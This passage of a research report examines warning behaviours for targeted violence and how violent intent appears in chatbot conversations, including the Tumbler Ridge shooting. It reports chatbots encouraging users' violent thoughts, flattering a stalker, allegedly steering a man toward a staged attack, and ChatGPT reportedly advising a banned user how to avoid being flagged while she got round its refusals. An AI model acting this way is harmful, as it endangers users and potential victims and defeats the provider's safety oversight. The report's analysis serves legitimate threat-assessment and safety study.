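| Direct threat | 1 | 12 | 0.3 | 111 | 91 | 1.1 |

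Among the threateners, leakage has the highest ratio of the eight warning behaviours. About 61% of those who became violent had also told a third party, compared with 14% of those who did not become violent. (The article gives 31.5% and 6.6% because it divides both counts by all 257 participants.) Direct threats barely separate the groups here. Everyone had to have made a threat to take part, and most had made it to the target, so direct threats were common in both groups, as leakage was among the German students.

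Almond and colleagues then asked which behaviours still predicted violence when they considered all eight together. They used stepwise logistic regression, which starts with the most informative behaviour and adds others one at a time until no addition significantly improves the prediction. The final model kept three behaviours. Pathway behaviour multiplied the odds of violence by about 4, and energy burst and novel aggression each multiplied them by about 3. The plausible ranges are wide, from 1.3 for the weakest of the three to more than 8 for the strongest.

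The final model does not include leakage (p = 0.12), but this does not contradict leakage's high ratio in the table. People who leaked had usually shown the other behaviours as well, so an assessor who already knew about the planning, the burst of activity and the first act of violence would learn little more from the leak. For an assessor who knows only about the leak, the simple comparison of 61% with 14% is more relevant. Because the behaviours overlap, multiplying the ratios in the table together would count much of the same information several times.

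The violent participants reported 5.3 warning behaviours on average and the others 2.1. Almond and colleagues found no combination that signals violence and suggest prioritising people who show more of the behaviours. An earlier paper by Almond and Douglas (2025) also found that the number of warning behaviours predicted violence, and that each behaviour was individually linked to it. But it used the same participants, so it is not independent confirmation.

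These numbers warrant caution because participants reported the threat, the warning behaviours and the violence themselves, in a single survey, in some cases years later. They may have remembered more warning signs because they knew the outcome, and some may have described behaviour that came after the violence. The survey also counted pushing, spitting and throwing objects as violence, and most such acts are not targeted violence.

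Of the 257 participants, 24 said that they had committed or attempted homicide. This is a surprisingly high proportion for a group in which 95% had at least some college education, and some people may have answered carelessly. The researchers removed 88 respondents who gave different answers when asked twice about their relationship to the victim, but this check would miss anyone who answered that question consistently and said yes to everything else. A few dozen such people would make all the warning behaviours appear to be associated with violence. However, direct threats were almost unrelated to the other seven behaviours, and we would expect them to be related if indiscriminate yes answers explained the whole pattern.

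### The content and timing of leaks

What leakers say might separate those who attack from those who do not. *Killing All Infidels* (Tampe and Bondü, 2025) tested this with the prosecution files of 48 people involved in 27 Islamist attacks in Germany and of 52 people who had leaked but had not carried out an attack. Counts of known attackers lack such a comparison group. By the broad German definition of leaking, 96% of the attackers had leaked, over an average of a year.

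The two groups' leaks differed significantly in content and other characteristics. Attackers rarely gave away details of the plan. They more often revealed an interest in terrorism or similar attacks, or that they were preparing something, and over time their leaks became more closely related to the attack. Tampe and Bondü used these differences to build LATERAN-IT, a tool that rates how seriously to take an Islamist leak. Such tools usually perform better on the cases used to build them than on new ones. Bastiaens, van Prooijen and Jelicic (2025), in *Seeing through Troubled Water*, review both LATERAN-IT and the TRAP-18 favourably but say both need further validation.

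Bastiaens and colleagues argue that assessors should concentrate on behaviour and give much less weight to radical beliefs. Their best evidence is a study by Jaskoski and colleagues, who interviewed 129 former radicals and extremists from 12 countries. Of those who had used violence, 87% had supported it, compared with 76% of those who had never used it, a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. Grievances were reported for 73% of the violent group and 81% of the non-violent group, a ratio of 0.9. Approval of violence may well separate extremists from the general public, but it is almost no help in predicting which extremists will act.

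The 2016 Nice attack, in which a man killed 86 people, illustrates the opposite error. According to Bastiaens and colleagues, he had been planning for up to a year but showed signs of religious radicalisation only two weeks before the attack. Anyone watching only for extremist beliefs would have had little time to notice him.

The timing of a leak is a poor guide to the date of an attack. In the German school cases studied by Ahlig and colleagues, the first leak came between 70 days and almost six years before the attack. Eight of the 11 attackers leaked or made a direct threat on the day of the attack or the day before. For those eight, the median number of recorded leaks rose from 2.5 in the whole period before the last six months to 9.5 in the last six months. Witnesses may remember recent remarks better, but the increase is large. The other three attackers made their last leak or threat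 55, 282 and 873 days before the attack, so a person who stops talking about violence has not necessarily given up the idea.

### Whether raters agree

A warning sign is of little use if two assessors disagree about whether it appears in the same file. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. The published values are high. Guldimann and Meloy report an average of 0.895 for the TRAP-18 in a study of 22 European terrorists, with individual items between 0.69 and 1. Challacombe and Lucas report 0.76, and Ahlig and colleagues report 0.89 across 1,141 coded behaviours. Meloy and colleagues did not calculate a kappa for the German school shooters and settled the coding by consensus.

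These figures come from researchers who worked together, used the same definitions and could read the whole file. Separate teams can differ far more. Meloy and colleagues found a direct threat in one of nine German school shootings, while Ahlig and colleagues, whose cases come from almost the same years, found one in 10 of 11 cases. Ahlig and colleagues think this may be because they counted any death threat against a person, even if that person was not a victim of the attack. Each team could apply its own definition consistently, and the two could still give an assessor opposite impressions of how common direct threats are.

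In *TRAP-18 Indicators Validated Through the Forensic Linguistic Analysis of Targeted Violence Manifestos*, Kupper and Meloy applied the TRAP-18 to 30 written and spoken manifestos, using only the language as evidence, and presented the result as support for its indicators. This is encouraging for anyone who has to judge a person from a conversation log. But all 30 manifestos came from people who had planned or committed an attack, and a manifesto is a deliberate explanation of violence. The study does not show how often the same indicators would appear in the writing of angry people who never hurt anyone.

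### Managing risk without predicting

Threat assessors, including Allely and Wicks, usually respond to this by saying that they aim to manage risk, not to predict who will attack. That makes a lot of sense, because a school can arrange counselling for a desperate pupil without believing that he would otherwise have killed someone, and the counselling may help him even if he never would have.

Assessors still have to decide whom to manage, which depends on judging who is more dangerous. Allely and Wicks acknowledge this about the TRAP-18, calling its rule that one warning behaviour requires active management a "rudimentary scoring system" that researchers can test. The table above allows a rough test, although neither sample consisted of terrorists. Leakage alone would have required active management for at least 28 of the 31 German students who posed no serious danger, and direct threats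 alone would have required it for at least 91 of the 124 nonviolent threateners. A rule that selects most people who have already come to notice does not help an assessor with limited time.

Counting the behaviours would work better, at least on Almond and colleagues' data. But Allely and Wicks say assessors should not count TRAP-18 items to determine the level of risk, because the instrument is meant to support professional judgement and has no tested cut-off scores. Not counting avoids false precision but makes the final judgement harder to check.

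The reply also assumes that management works, and some evidence supports this. Ahlig and colleagues cite a study by Silva and Greene-Colozzi (2022), which found that 65% of the foiled school attacks in the United States were foiled because the plotter leaked their intent. Stopping somebody who is about to attack clearly prevents harm. It is much harder to show that months of interviews, monitoring and counselling do, because, as Guldimann and Meloy acknowledge, the professional will usually never know whether the attack would have happened without them. The 23 people in the 2019 study did not attack after the authorities managed them, but most people who worry the authorities never attack anyway.

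Meindl, Ivy and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Functional Account of Mass-Shooting*, make nearly the opposite criticism. They are behaviour analysts, who explain behaviour by the circumstances that prompt and reward it. In their view, knowing that planning or threats precede shootings may help to predict a shooting, but it doesn't show how to change the person's behaviour. That requires finding out what the person gets from the threats. If a young man makes them because they bring him attention, an intervention that gives him attention for something else might reduce the threats and also make a shooting less likely. Their account is theoretical, still needs testing, and covers only shooters who seek fame. But it does identify a gap in the argument for management, because warning behaviours alone don't show which intervention a person needs.

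Almond and colleagues recommend studies that follow people from the time a threat comes to light, so that researchers record warning behaviours before anyone knows the outcome. These studies could also compare people who received different kinds of help. Until they are done, the case for managing threats without predicting who will attack is strongest where the response is mild enough to be worth offering to many people who would never have attacked. A school can talk to a pupil, call the parents and monitor the situation for a few months. A provider has fewer ways to do any of this because it usually knows the person only through an account.

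## How violent intent appears in chatbot conversations

A provider knows a user mostly through what the user types. In several attacks since the start of 2025, the attacker or the accused had typed a great deal to a chatbot, including questions about weapons and earlier killers, complaints of loneliness, and talk of suicide. But few of the published messages plainly state intent, so the idea of leakage, which the FBI developed for school shootings, may not fit them.

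### Whether a chatbot is a third party

A statement of violent intent to a chatbot can reasonably be called leakage if someone at the provider could have read it before the attack. Leakage requires a third party, and the provider can be one even if no person ever reads the conversation, because it stores the conversation and can have an employee read it. A user who types that he is going to kill his foreman has therefore told a company, even if he doesn't think of it that way, and O'Toole's original definition covered clues that people give unintentionally. If he runs the chatbot on his own computer and no company can see the conversation, his statement is closer to an entry in a private diary.

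Some commercial accounts are nearly as closed. Mother Jones, an American magazine that interviewed five threat assessment leaders and two AI experts, reports that the terms of business accounts largely keep the provider from seeing their chats. More than 9 million people use ChatGPT through such accounts. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reserves the right to monitor them for safety, but one of the magazine's industry sources called these accounts a blind spot.

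A chat can be as long and candid as a diary, but a chatbot also replies, and people use it to find practical information, as they do a search engine. Tim Marple, who has worked at Google and on OpenAI's investigations team, says in The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026) that a bare search about bombs is "extremely cryptic", while a conversation contains much more to judge by. He adds that novelists, people indulging a fantasy and researchers testing the chatbot all produce conversations that look like threats.

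A human confidant usually knows more than a search engine or chatbot provider. An apprentice's cousin can see that he has stopped going to work, ask him what is wrong, and tell his parents. Any stranger who sees a social media post can report it, whereas usually only the provider can report a chat.

NYU Center on Tech Policy's *Between 998 and 911* also points out that a chatbot may pick up signs of a violent plan before the user has threatened anyone in public, come to the notice of the police or clearly broken the law. This makes chats attractive to people who want to prevent attacks, but it also means that a reviewer may have nothing else to check the chat against.

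### Five cases and the evidence for them

The fullest record comes from the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026) reports that two people died and six were wounded. The accused, then a 20-year-old student, has pleaded not guilty. His chat logs are prosecution evidence. WBBJ's *Alleged Florida State shooter used ChatGPT to plan attack, victim's attorneys claim* reports that the exhibits include more than 270 OpenAI images and ChatGPT conversations, and that local reporters obtained the logs from the state attorney's office.

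Orlando Weekly describes more than 13,000 messages between the student and ChatGPT, going back to March 2024, or roughly 30 a day. Most of the subjects were ordinary. ClickOrlando's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026) lists history, Christianity, exercise, weight loss and a video game. He asked ChatGPT to compare him with one of the game's characters. But he also asked about terrorism, how the university handles suicides and how Florida treats school shooters, and he repeatedly referred to the Oklahoma City bomber.

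On the day of the shooting, the suspect wrote that God had abandoned him. Some hours later he asked how the country would react to a shooting at Florida State, according to messages described in The New York Times' *Criminal inquiry into ChatGPT after claims chatbot advised university shooter suspect*. ChatGPT answered within seconds, describing a lockdown, national news coverage and presidential condolences. He also asked practical questions about firearms and about the student union, which is near where the shooting took place.

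The practical questions are pathway behaviour, the despair that morning suggests last resort behaviour, and the interest in the bomber may be identification. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has argued in court that it could not have known what the shooter planned. That is plausible for most of the 13 months, but much less convincing for the last few hours, when he expressed despair, asked about a shooting at his own university and asked practical questions, all close together. However, a reviewer would have had only those hours to notice and act. Bond (2026), in *OpenAI is under scrutiny after two mass shooters used ChatGPT*, says it is not known whether OpenAI's systems had flagged the account beforehand.

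The logs in the Las Vegas case are also reliable, because OpenAI gave them to the police. On New Year's Day 2025, a soldier set off an explosion in a vehicle outside a hotel. He died and seven bystanders were injured. Five days earlier, The Star reports, he had asked ChatGPT about explosive material and staying anonymous. An OpenAI investigator looked for his account only after the police had identified him. The reported questions show pathway behaviour, but no grievance, despair or stated target. OpenAI said ChatGPT gave him publicly available information and warned him against harmful or illegal activities.

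In May 2025 a 16-year-old boy stabbed three 14-year-old girls at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. All three survived. The Finnish news service MTV Uutiset reports that the district court convicted him of three attempted murders, found him not criminally responsible and ordered psychiatric treatment. The court concluded that he had wanted to kill the girls and become famous for it.

The first evidence that he had used ChatGPT was his manifesto. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1489* (2026), later reports from the court described hundreds of searches or queries involving AI, on subjects including school attacks and manifestos. It is unclear how many of these were ChatGPT conversations. Accounts also differ on how long he used it. Varga (2026), in *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot*, gives six months, but the Mother Jones figure of nearly four months is better sourced because it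 comes from a CNN report based on court documents.

The boy also leaked his plans to people. He emailed a newspaper the manifesto setting them out, though GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, says he did so just before the attack. The email was leakage by any definition, but it came so late that it was nearly useless as a warning. His queries were available months earlier, but they show pathway behaviour and possibly identification, and they might have looked much like another teenager's morbid curiosity.

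The public knows about the chats in the Pittsburgh case mainly because the user described them on his podcast. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (2026) records that a 31-year-old man admitted stalking, harassing and threatening 11 women between May and November 2025. He had called ChatGPT his "therapist" and "best friend". According to the indictment described in Court Watch's *ChatGPT told a violent stalker to embrace the haters, indictment says*, ChatGPT encouraged him to continue the podcast despite his "haters", keep messaging women, and go to athletic venues to meet a wife. His guilty plea is good evidence of the stalking but weaker evidence of what ChatGPT wrote, because that account comes from him and he had reason to make it flattering.

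He showed fixation, made direct threats, and called himself "God's assassin", which suggests identification. Nearly all of this happened in public or in front of the victims. Gyms had banned him and two women had obtained protection orders, so it was clear without his chat history that he was dangerous.

In March 2026 a father sued Google, blaming its chatbot Gemini for his 36-year-old son's suicide. *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) reports his claim that, before the suicide, Gemini guided the son on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami International Airport. The complaint, which the Miami Herald quotes, alleges that Gemini convinced the son that it was conscious, that they were in love, and that he had been chosen to lead a war to free it. He allegedly went there armed, gave up the mission when an expected truck did not arrive,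 and killed himself a few days later. Google responded that its safeguards generally perform well but that AI models are not perfect.

If the complaint is accurate, the son came to see himself as a soldier in a cause, which is identification, but the violent plan came from the chatbot. Leakage occurs when a person reveals an intent they already have, so a reviewer who read only the son's messages might have missed the most alarming part of the conversation.

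### What the warning behaviours look like in a chat

The table lists ways each warning behaviour could appear in a chat, with the closest example from these cases. The matches are extrapolated, because the studies that compared attackers with other people used police files, court records and surveys, not chats.

| Warning behaviour | Possible form in a chat | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Practical questions about weapons, places or the police | Florida, Las Vegas and Finland |
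| Fixation | Returning for weeks to one person or grievance while mentioning fewer friends and less work | Pittsburgh, though the evidence comes mainly from outside the chat |
| Identification | Admiring earlier attackers, or describing oneself as a soldier or avenger | Florida, possibly, and the allegations about Gemini |
| Novel aggression | Describing a first assault on somebody | None in the five cases |
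| Energy burst | A sudden rise in the number or length of conversations about the target | None established |
| Leakage | Saying that one is going to harm someone | None clearly reported in the five cases |
| Last resort | Despair combined with talk of violence and of time running out | Florida, on the day of the shooting |
| Direct threat | Asking for help with a threat to send to the target | A case described to Mother Jones, in which someone used a chatbot to write threats and emailed them to the victims |

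Pathway behaviour is the most common match, and it separated attackers from others in most of the comparison studies. But those studies mostly looked at whole case files. Someone who has watched a house, bought a weapon and written a dated plan has plainly moved towards an attack, whereas someone who has asked a chatbot ten questions may have done nothing else. The likelihood ratio of about 15 from the German schools therefore can't be assumed to hold for chats.

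Questions are harder to interpret than statements. Riedman reports in *ChatGPT advised school shooter before rural Minnesota attack* that a week before shooting a student and himself, the attacker asked ChatGPT whether a man who kills, repents and then kills himself goes to heaven or hell. The question reads like a confession after the shooting, but beforehand it could have come from a theology student, a crime novelist or a suicidal person who didn't want to hurt anyone else. It named no target and expressed no intent, so it would not count as leakage under Meloy and O'Toole's definition, although it might under the broader German concept of leaking.

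People also put violent ideas into fiction. *Mother Jones* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report on a Texas teenager who spent hours asking ChatGPT to create scenarios in which he attacked his own school. OpenAI's leaders decided not to contact the authorities, and the company knows of no violence by him since. A story like this can be a rehearsal, a way to cope with anger, or just fiction. The teenager's choice of his real school and of himself as the attacker are better reasons for concern than the violence, which is common in fiction.

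Intent may also build up over months, so no single conversation shows it. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026), by ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism, recommends testing chatbots on longer and escalating conversations. Varga wants providers to look for change across sessions, such as a narrowing grievance or language that sounds like rehearsal. One advantage of chat logs is that they record the time of every message, whereas threat assessors usually have to reconstruct an energy burst from witnesses' memories. But the record is complete only if the person uses one account and tells the chatbot what matters.

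### A listener that answers

Andrea Ringrose, a threat assessment practitioner in Vancouver, calls what she sees in chatbot cases "facilitated fixation." She told Mother Jones that vulnerable people are looking for validation of how they feel, and now have tools that can also help them put together a plan within minutes. Her term covers two effects, which can occur separately. A chatbot may deepen a person's preoccupation by agreeing with it, and it may provide information that moves the person along the pathway to violence. The Las Vegas questions are evidence only of the second effect, and the Pittsburgh man's account is mostly evidence of the first.

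Another of the magazine's sources, who has psychiatric expertise, had seen both effects in about half a dozen recent threat cases. He described insecure people who found technical information exciting in itself because it made them feel powerful. He also said chatbots prolong conversations by repeating a person's own thoughts back to them.

The best direct evidence on how chatbots respond comes from Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They collected the logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots, containing 391,562 messages in all. A language model searched the messages for 28 kinds of content, and two researchers then read every message that it had marked as expressing violent thoughts towards others. They confirmed 82 of the 133. In a third of these cases the chatbot encouraged the violent thoughts,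 and in about a sixth it discouraged violence. (One passage in the paper gives 17% for encouragement, which looks like a mix-up of the two figures.)

One participant believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would find a way to kill the people there. His message explicitly states intent against a target, so it counts as leakage if the provider could have read it. The chatbot suggested that he try to bring her back first and then, if he still wanted revenge, take revenge as "retribution incarnate". A friend might have been frightened, argued with him or called someone.

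The study shows that a chatbot can encourage someone who has openly expressed a wish to kill, but its sample cannot show how chatbots usually behave. The participants came forward because something had gone wrong, most of the identified conversations were with one older model, GPT-4o, and the 82 messages came from too few people to be treated as independent cases.

Young mass shooters are often deeply ambivalent about killing and dying, a threat assessment expert told Mother Jones, so a listener should ask what is wrong, show care, and urge them to tell an adult. The FBI study of active shooters found that friends and relatives often do speak to a future attacker. Those conversations did not prevent the attacks, but a listener who agrees with everything does nothing to support the person's doubts.

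Varga goes further and argues that a chatbot can shape violent intent as well as be used by someone who already has it. In his account, the chatbot validates a grievance, the user grows attached to the chatbot, and each conversation starts from what the last one made normal. Because the chatbot reflects the user's language, the resulting beliefs feel like the user's own, so their source is harder to discredit. He cites the man who broke into Windsor Castle in 2021 after exchanging about 5,000 messages with a chatbot he treated as a partner.

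Varga bases parts of this account on research into chatbots and attachment, and other parts are his own extension of ideas about radicalisation. He acknowledges that the cases do not prove a single causal pathway. He also developed a commercial system for monitoring AI conversations, so he has an interest in the problem being large. His claim that radicalisation through chatbots gives no observable signs until very late seems too strong. The Pittsburgh man threatened women on a podcast. The attacker in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, killed eight people months after OpenAI had banned her account, and the police already knew of other worrying behaviour by her.

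### Whether chatbot cases are rising

Several threat assessment leaders told Mother Jones that high-risk cases involving chatbots are rising in schools, workplaces and elsewhere. They said most of these cases are out of public view and only a few have ended in attacks. Some think chatbots are uniquely able to speed up violent thinking and planning. In a report covered by Newsradio WFLA Orlando's *AI Report* (2026), the American gun control group Everytown for Gun Safety makes the stronger claim that chatbots are making mass shootings worse.

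The practitioners are probably right that they see more such cases. They handle confidential files and have no obvious reason to invent the trend. But ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million users by early 2026. With that many users, more people who are planning violence will use it too, even if it has no effect on them. Investigators have also started asking about chatbots, so they will find chats they would once have missed. To show that chatbots increase violence, researchers would have to find that people who use them attack more often, or sooner, than similar people with similar grievances who don't.

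One leading practitioner told the magazine that individual cases don't necessarily prove that the technology alone can cause violence, because many things influence an attacker's motives. The Finnish court found the boy not criminally responsible, and the Florida student had written about suicide for months. These points are good reasons to doubt that a chatbot caused an attack by itself, but they don't rule out that it made an attack more likely, earlier or worse, which are the effects that worry Ringrose and her colleagues.

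### The conversations nobody has published

Most of the published chats come from people who attacked someone or are accused of it. After the violence, OpenAI looked up the Las Vegas soldier and identified an account linked to the Florida student. Reporters obtained the Florida logs because of the prosecution. Nobody looks up the account of a user who asked the same questions but attacked no one. The figures on leakage among known attackers also leave out people who never attacked anyone, but researchers in that field at least have police records of threats that were not carried out. Providers have published no comparable set of violent chats.

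The messages quoted from each log are also a selection. The Florida student's account held more than 13,000 messages, and newspapers have quoted the most disturbing. In an article that quotes 20 of them, he appears to be heading for an attack. Someone who read the whole log in order, without knowing how it ended, would mostly have seen a student talking about exercise, religion and video games. Even among the harmed users studied by Moore and colleagues, only about one message in 4,800 expressed a confirmed violent thought.

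The few known cases without an attack include the Texas teenager and the half-dozen threat cases described to Mother Jones, in which professionals intervened before any violence occurred. But these people were noticed because someone was already worried, so they are not typical of users who write about violence.

Moore and colleagues ask companies to give independent researchers anonymised data on harmful events, including uncertain and borderline ones in which no harm followed. They are mainly concerned with delusions and suicide, but the same data would help in studying violent intent. Researchers could estimate how often violence follows if they had a random sample of users who had asked about past shooters, written an attack scene or spoken of killing someone. Only the providers currently have those conversations, and they would usually not know what the user did next.

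## The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI employees reviewed ChatGPT conversations in which a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, discussed gun violence. They debated whether to tell the police. The company banned her account but did not report her. On 10 February 2026, she killed eight people.

### The flag, the ban and the second account

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's explanation of the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. An automated system detected the user's account and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether she had broken OpenAI's usage policies and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI found that she had broken the policies and banned her. It made no referral because, O'Leary writes, it did not identify the "credible and imminent planning" that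 its threshold for referral required.

Mother Jones adds that the system had flagged extensive activity describing scenarios of gun violence, and that company leaders made the decision after a group of employees debated it. The Wall Street Journal first reported this sequence of events, and OpenAI later confirmed it. The company has since said that it is cautious about referrals in general to protect users' privacy and to avoid the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause a person and their family.

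As far as anyone knows, OpenAI was right that no attack was imminent in June, since the attack came eight months later. But requiring imminence is a problem because first leaks can come months or years before an attack, as they did in the German school cases. A provider that waits for signs of an imminent attack will fail to act on many early leaks.

After the ban she opened a second account and went on using ChatGPT. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who return, but it missed her. O'Leary says the company discovered the second account only after her name became public. The automated system may still have flagged what she wrote there without linking it to the banned account. The journalist Mark Follman, who has covered the case for the magazine, asked OpenAI whether it had and got no answer, according to Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises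 'serious questions' about OpenAI*.

A threat assessor with decades of experience told Mother Jones that people often work around account bans and keep refining their ideas. A source in Canadian law enforcement thought the ban looked like an attempt to limit the company's own risk, since the user could go to another chatbot. Banning her without reporting her made OpenAI less likely to see what she wrote next and gave nobody else a reason to look for it.

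### The attack and its aftermath

The 18-year-old attacker killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she killed five pupils and an educator before killing herself. Newsday reports that another 25 people were injured.

Two days later, OpenAI began contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which polices the town. By 21 February the public knew about the earlier flag from reports such as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Solomon and three other ministers met the company that week, and O'Leary's letter followed on 26 February.

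Several inquiries are still under way. The RCMP (2026) says a criminal investigation is continuing and charges remain possible. The BC Coroners Service (2026) has ordered a public inquest. JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* lists the inquest's subjects as AI's role, the source of the weapons, possible state failures, and mental health care in remote areas. The province's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to hand over documents, and the company has asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

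### What the chats contained

Most of what the public knows about the conversations comes from two articles that Follman published in September and November 2026. He told CTV News that he had reviewed "significant portions" of the ChatGPT history and spoken to several people who knew about the matter. The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) notes that he has not identified them.

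According to the September article, OpenAI closed her first account because she had asked for advice about mass-killing scenarios set in a famous, real shopping mall. She told ChatGPT about the ban from her second account. ChatGPT explained why her messages had been flagged and advised her on how to avoid being flagged again. It sometimes refused her requests or pushed back, but she found ways around the refusals.

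The two accounts also contained discussions of weapons, long fantasies about mass killing, talk of becoming notorious, and uploaded images of violence and self-harm. Her last exchanges, on the day of the attack, were about earlier shootings. According to Joveski (2026), in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, the November article alleges that ChatGPT also gave her advice on making and using weapon accessories.

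If these reports are accurate, the second account showed clear pathway behaviour, because she was making things as well as asking about them. The first account is harder to classify. A scenario set in a real mall is more worrying than one set in an invented place, but it is not a statement that she was going to attack the mall, and the published material includes no such statement. OpenAI made the same decision about the Texas teenager, whose scenarios about his own school had arguably given it more cause for concern, and it knows of no violence by him.

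A court ruling gives the articles some support. On 3 December 2026, US district judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that the chat logs be released on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had fought to keep them sealed. Corley refused partly because media coverage had already made many of the communications public, which she probably would not have written if the published extracts were invented. She also describes a user who had identified herself as a minor struggling with her mental health. A reviewer might have treated that as a reason for concern or a reason to be gentle.

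The ruling does not show whether Follman's extracts are typical of the thousands of messages in the logs. It also matters which account each message came from, because the reviewers in June 2025 could have read only the first account, and much of the worst material Follman describes came later.

### Who decided

The evidence that some employees wanted to call the police is fairly good. The Wall Street Journal reported it, and the lawsuits against OpenAI repeat it in more detail. Families filed the first seven in San Francisco in April 2026. NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) reports that one of these complaints alleges a safety team urged managers to notify the authorities, but company leaders chose to deactivate the account instead. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that, according to the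 plaintiffs, two of the employees who reviewed the account believed its user posed a credible threat of serious physical harm.

There is much less evidence about who overruled them. On 2 September, people who had been at the school during the shooting filed 30 more complaints. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports their allegation that the decision came from the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy. One complaint alleges that Chris Lehane, who leads the team, or someone under him made the decision, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ratified it. This allegation is made "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes it but does not claim to know it first-hand. Lehane is not a defendant.

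Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original referral decision or that the investigators report to him. They report to Kwon, as does the legal department. Kwon also denied that politics or public relations had played any part. But in the statements NPR quotes, he does not say who made the decision or whether the investigators had recommended a report. His account of Lehane's role could be true even if, as the plaintiffs claim, reviewers wanted to call the police.

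Tim Marple, who worked on the investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the outcome did not surprise him and blamed incompetence and greed. He was there a year before this case, so at most he can speak to the company's usual practices.

What OpenAI would need to fix depends on how the decision was made. If trained investigators judged the threat credible and an executive with other concerns overruled them, the company should change who makes the final decision. If the investigators applied the threshold and found that the case didn't meet it, the threshold was the problem, and a more independent team would have made the same decision.

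### What police and health services already knew

The police had known about her for years. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) quotes Dwayne McDonald, the RCMP's commanding officer in British Columbia, who said that officers had visited the home several times over concerns about her mental health. They had apprehended her more than once for assessment under the province's Mental Health Act, and some of these assessments led to a hospital stay. Mother Jones reports that one visit, in 2023, came after she started a fire while high on hallucinogenic mushrooms. She also had a history of suicidal thoughts.

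Island Social Trends reported that she had received psychiatric care in Prince George, and CKOM reported that she had left school about four years before the attack. McDonald could not confirm whether she was in treatment when it happened.

Police had also taken guns from the home a couple of years earlier. My Mountain View Now's *RCMP identify suspect in Tumbler Ridge shooting that left 9 dead* reports that the guns' legal owner, whom McDonald did not name, successfully petitioned to get them back. McDonald said police had never seized the gun they believe the suspect used at home or the main one she used at the school, and did not know where the school gun had come from. Bronskill's (2026) *RCMP boss Duheme says it's still too soon to release details* reports that in September the RCMP's commissioner was still withholding information about the firearms.

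Mother Jones reported that she had also signalled on social media that she wanted to harm herself and others, but nothing published so far shows that the police had seen those posts. The information was scattered, much as Silver and colleagues found among active shooters. The police knew about the crises and the guns, doctors knew about her illness, and OpenAI knew she was asking about mass killings.

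### The apology and the revised rules

In a letter to the town dated 23 April 2026, Altman wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" about the account banned in June. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". In November OpenAI's lawyers asked the court to dismiss all 41 lawsuits over the shooting, arguing among other things that neither the company nor Altman had a duty to warn the police. That argument is compatible with the apology, because Altman can regret the decision without accepting that the law required a different one.

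In her February letter, O'Leary had already written that OpenAI would refer the June account to the police if it discovered it today, because its revised criteria allow for users who never discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. This commitment has some value, but OpenAI was judging a single account and knew what the user had gone on to do, so the letter doesn't show how well the new criteria distinguish dangerous users from others.

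Osman (2026) reports in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that Solomon told Altman in March to review every message OpenAI had flagged in the past year and reassess whether the RCMP should see it. Counting the accounts that meet the new criteria would show how many other people OpenAI would have reported along with the Tumbler Ridge shooter.

O'Leary does not say in her letter when the more flexible criteria took effect. She says that OpenAI began working with outside experts on its criteria "several months" before the letter, so probably before the attack. If the new criteria were already in use by then, a second look at recently banned accounts would have turned up the attacker's while there was still time to report it.

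### What a report in June 2025 could have added

Soon after the news broke, Eby said that OpenAI seemed to have had the opportunity to prevent the killings, but Mother Jones says this is difficult to know.

A report would have alerted the police to her scenarios of mass murder, which they apparently did not know about. The contacts that McDonald described were about her mental health, and officers who think they are dealing with a suicidal teenager will ask different questions from officers who have read such scenarios. The police could also have interpreted the conversations better than OpenAI could. A reviewer had to judge her as one of a large number of users who write violent scenarios, nearly all of them harmless, while an officer in Tumbler Ridge would have recognized her as one of very few residents with repeated psychiatric crises, a past gun seizure at home and a newly reported interest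 in massacres. The base rate of violence is far higher in that second group, so the same conversations would have justified much more concern.

The report would probably have pointed to the wrong place. The scenarios known from the first account involved a famous mall, but she attacked her family and a local school. The FBI study of active shooters found that leaks often fail to reveal the real target. Guarding the mall would not have stopped the attack, so the report would have been useful only if the police had assessed her.

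### What would have had to follow

The police would first have had to find her. They probably could have, because OpenAI connected the second account to her once it had her name, which suggests that her account details were traceable. The report would then have had to reach officers who knew her history. OpenAI promised to set up direct points of contact with Canadian police only after the attack, so a report in June 2025 might have passed through several offices first. But somebody would likely have recognised the name, because the town was small and officers had been to the house repeatedly.

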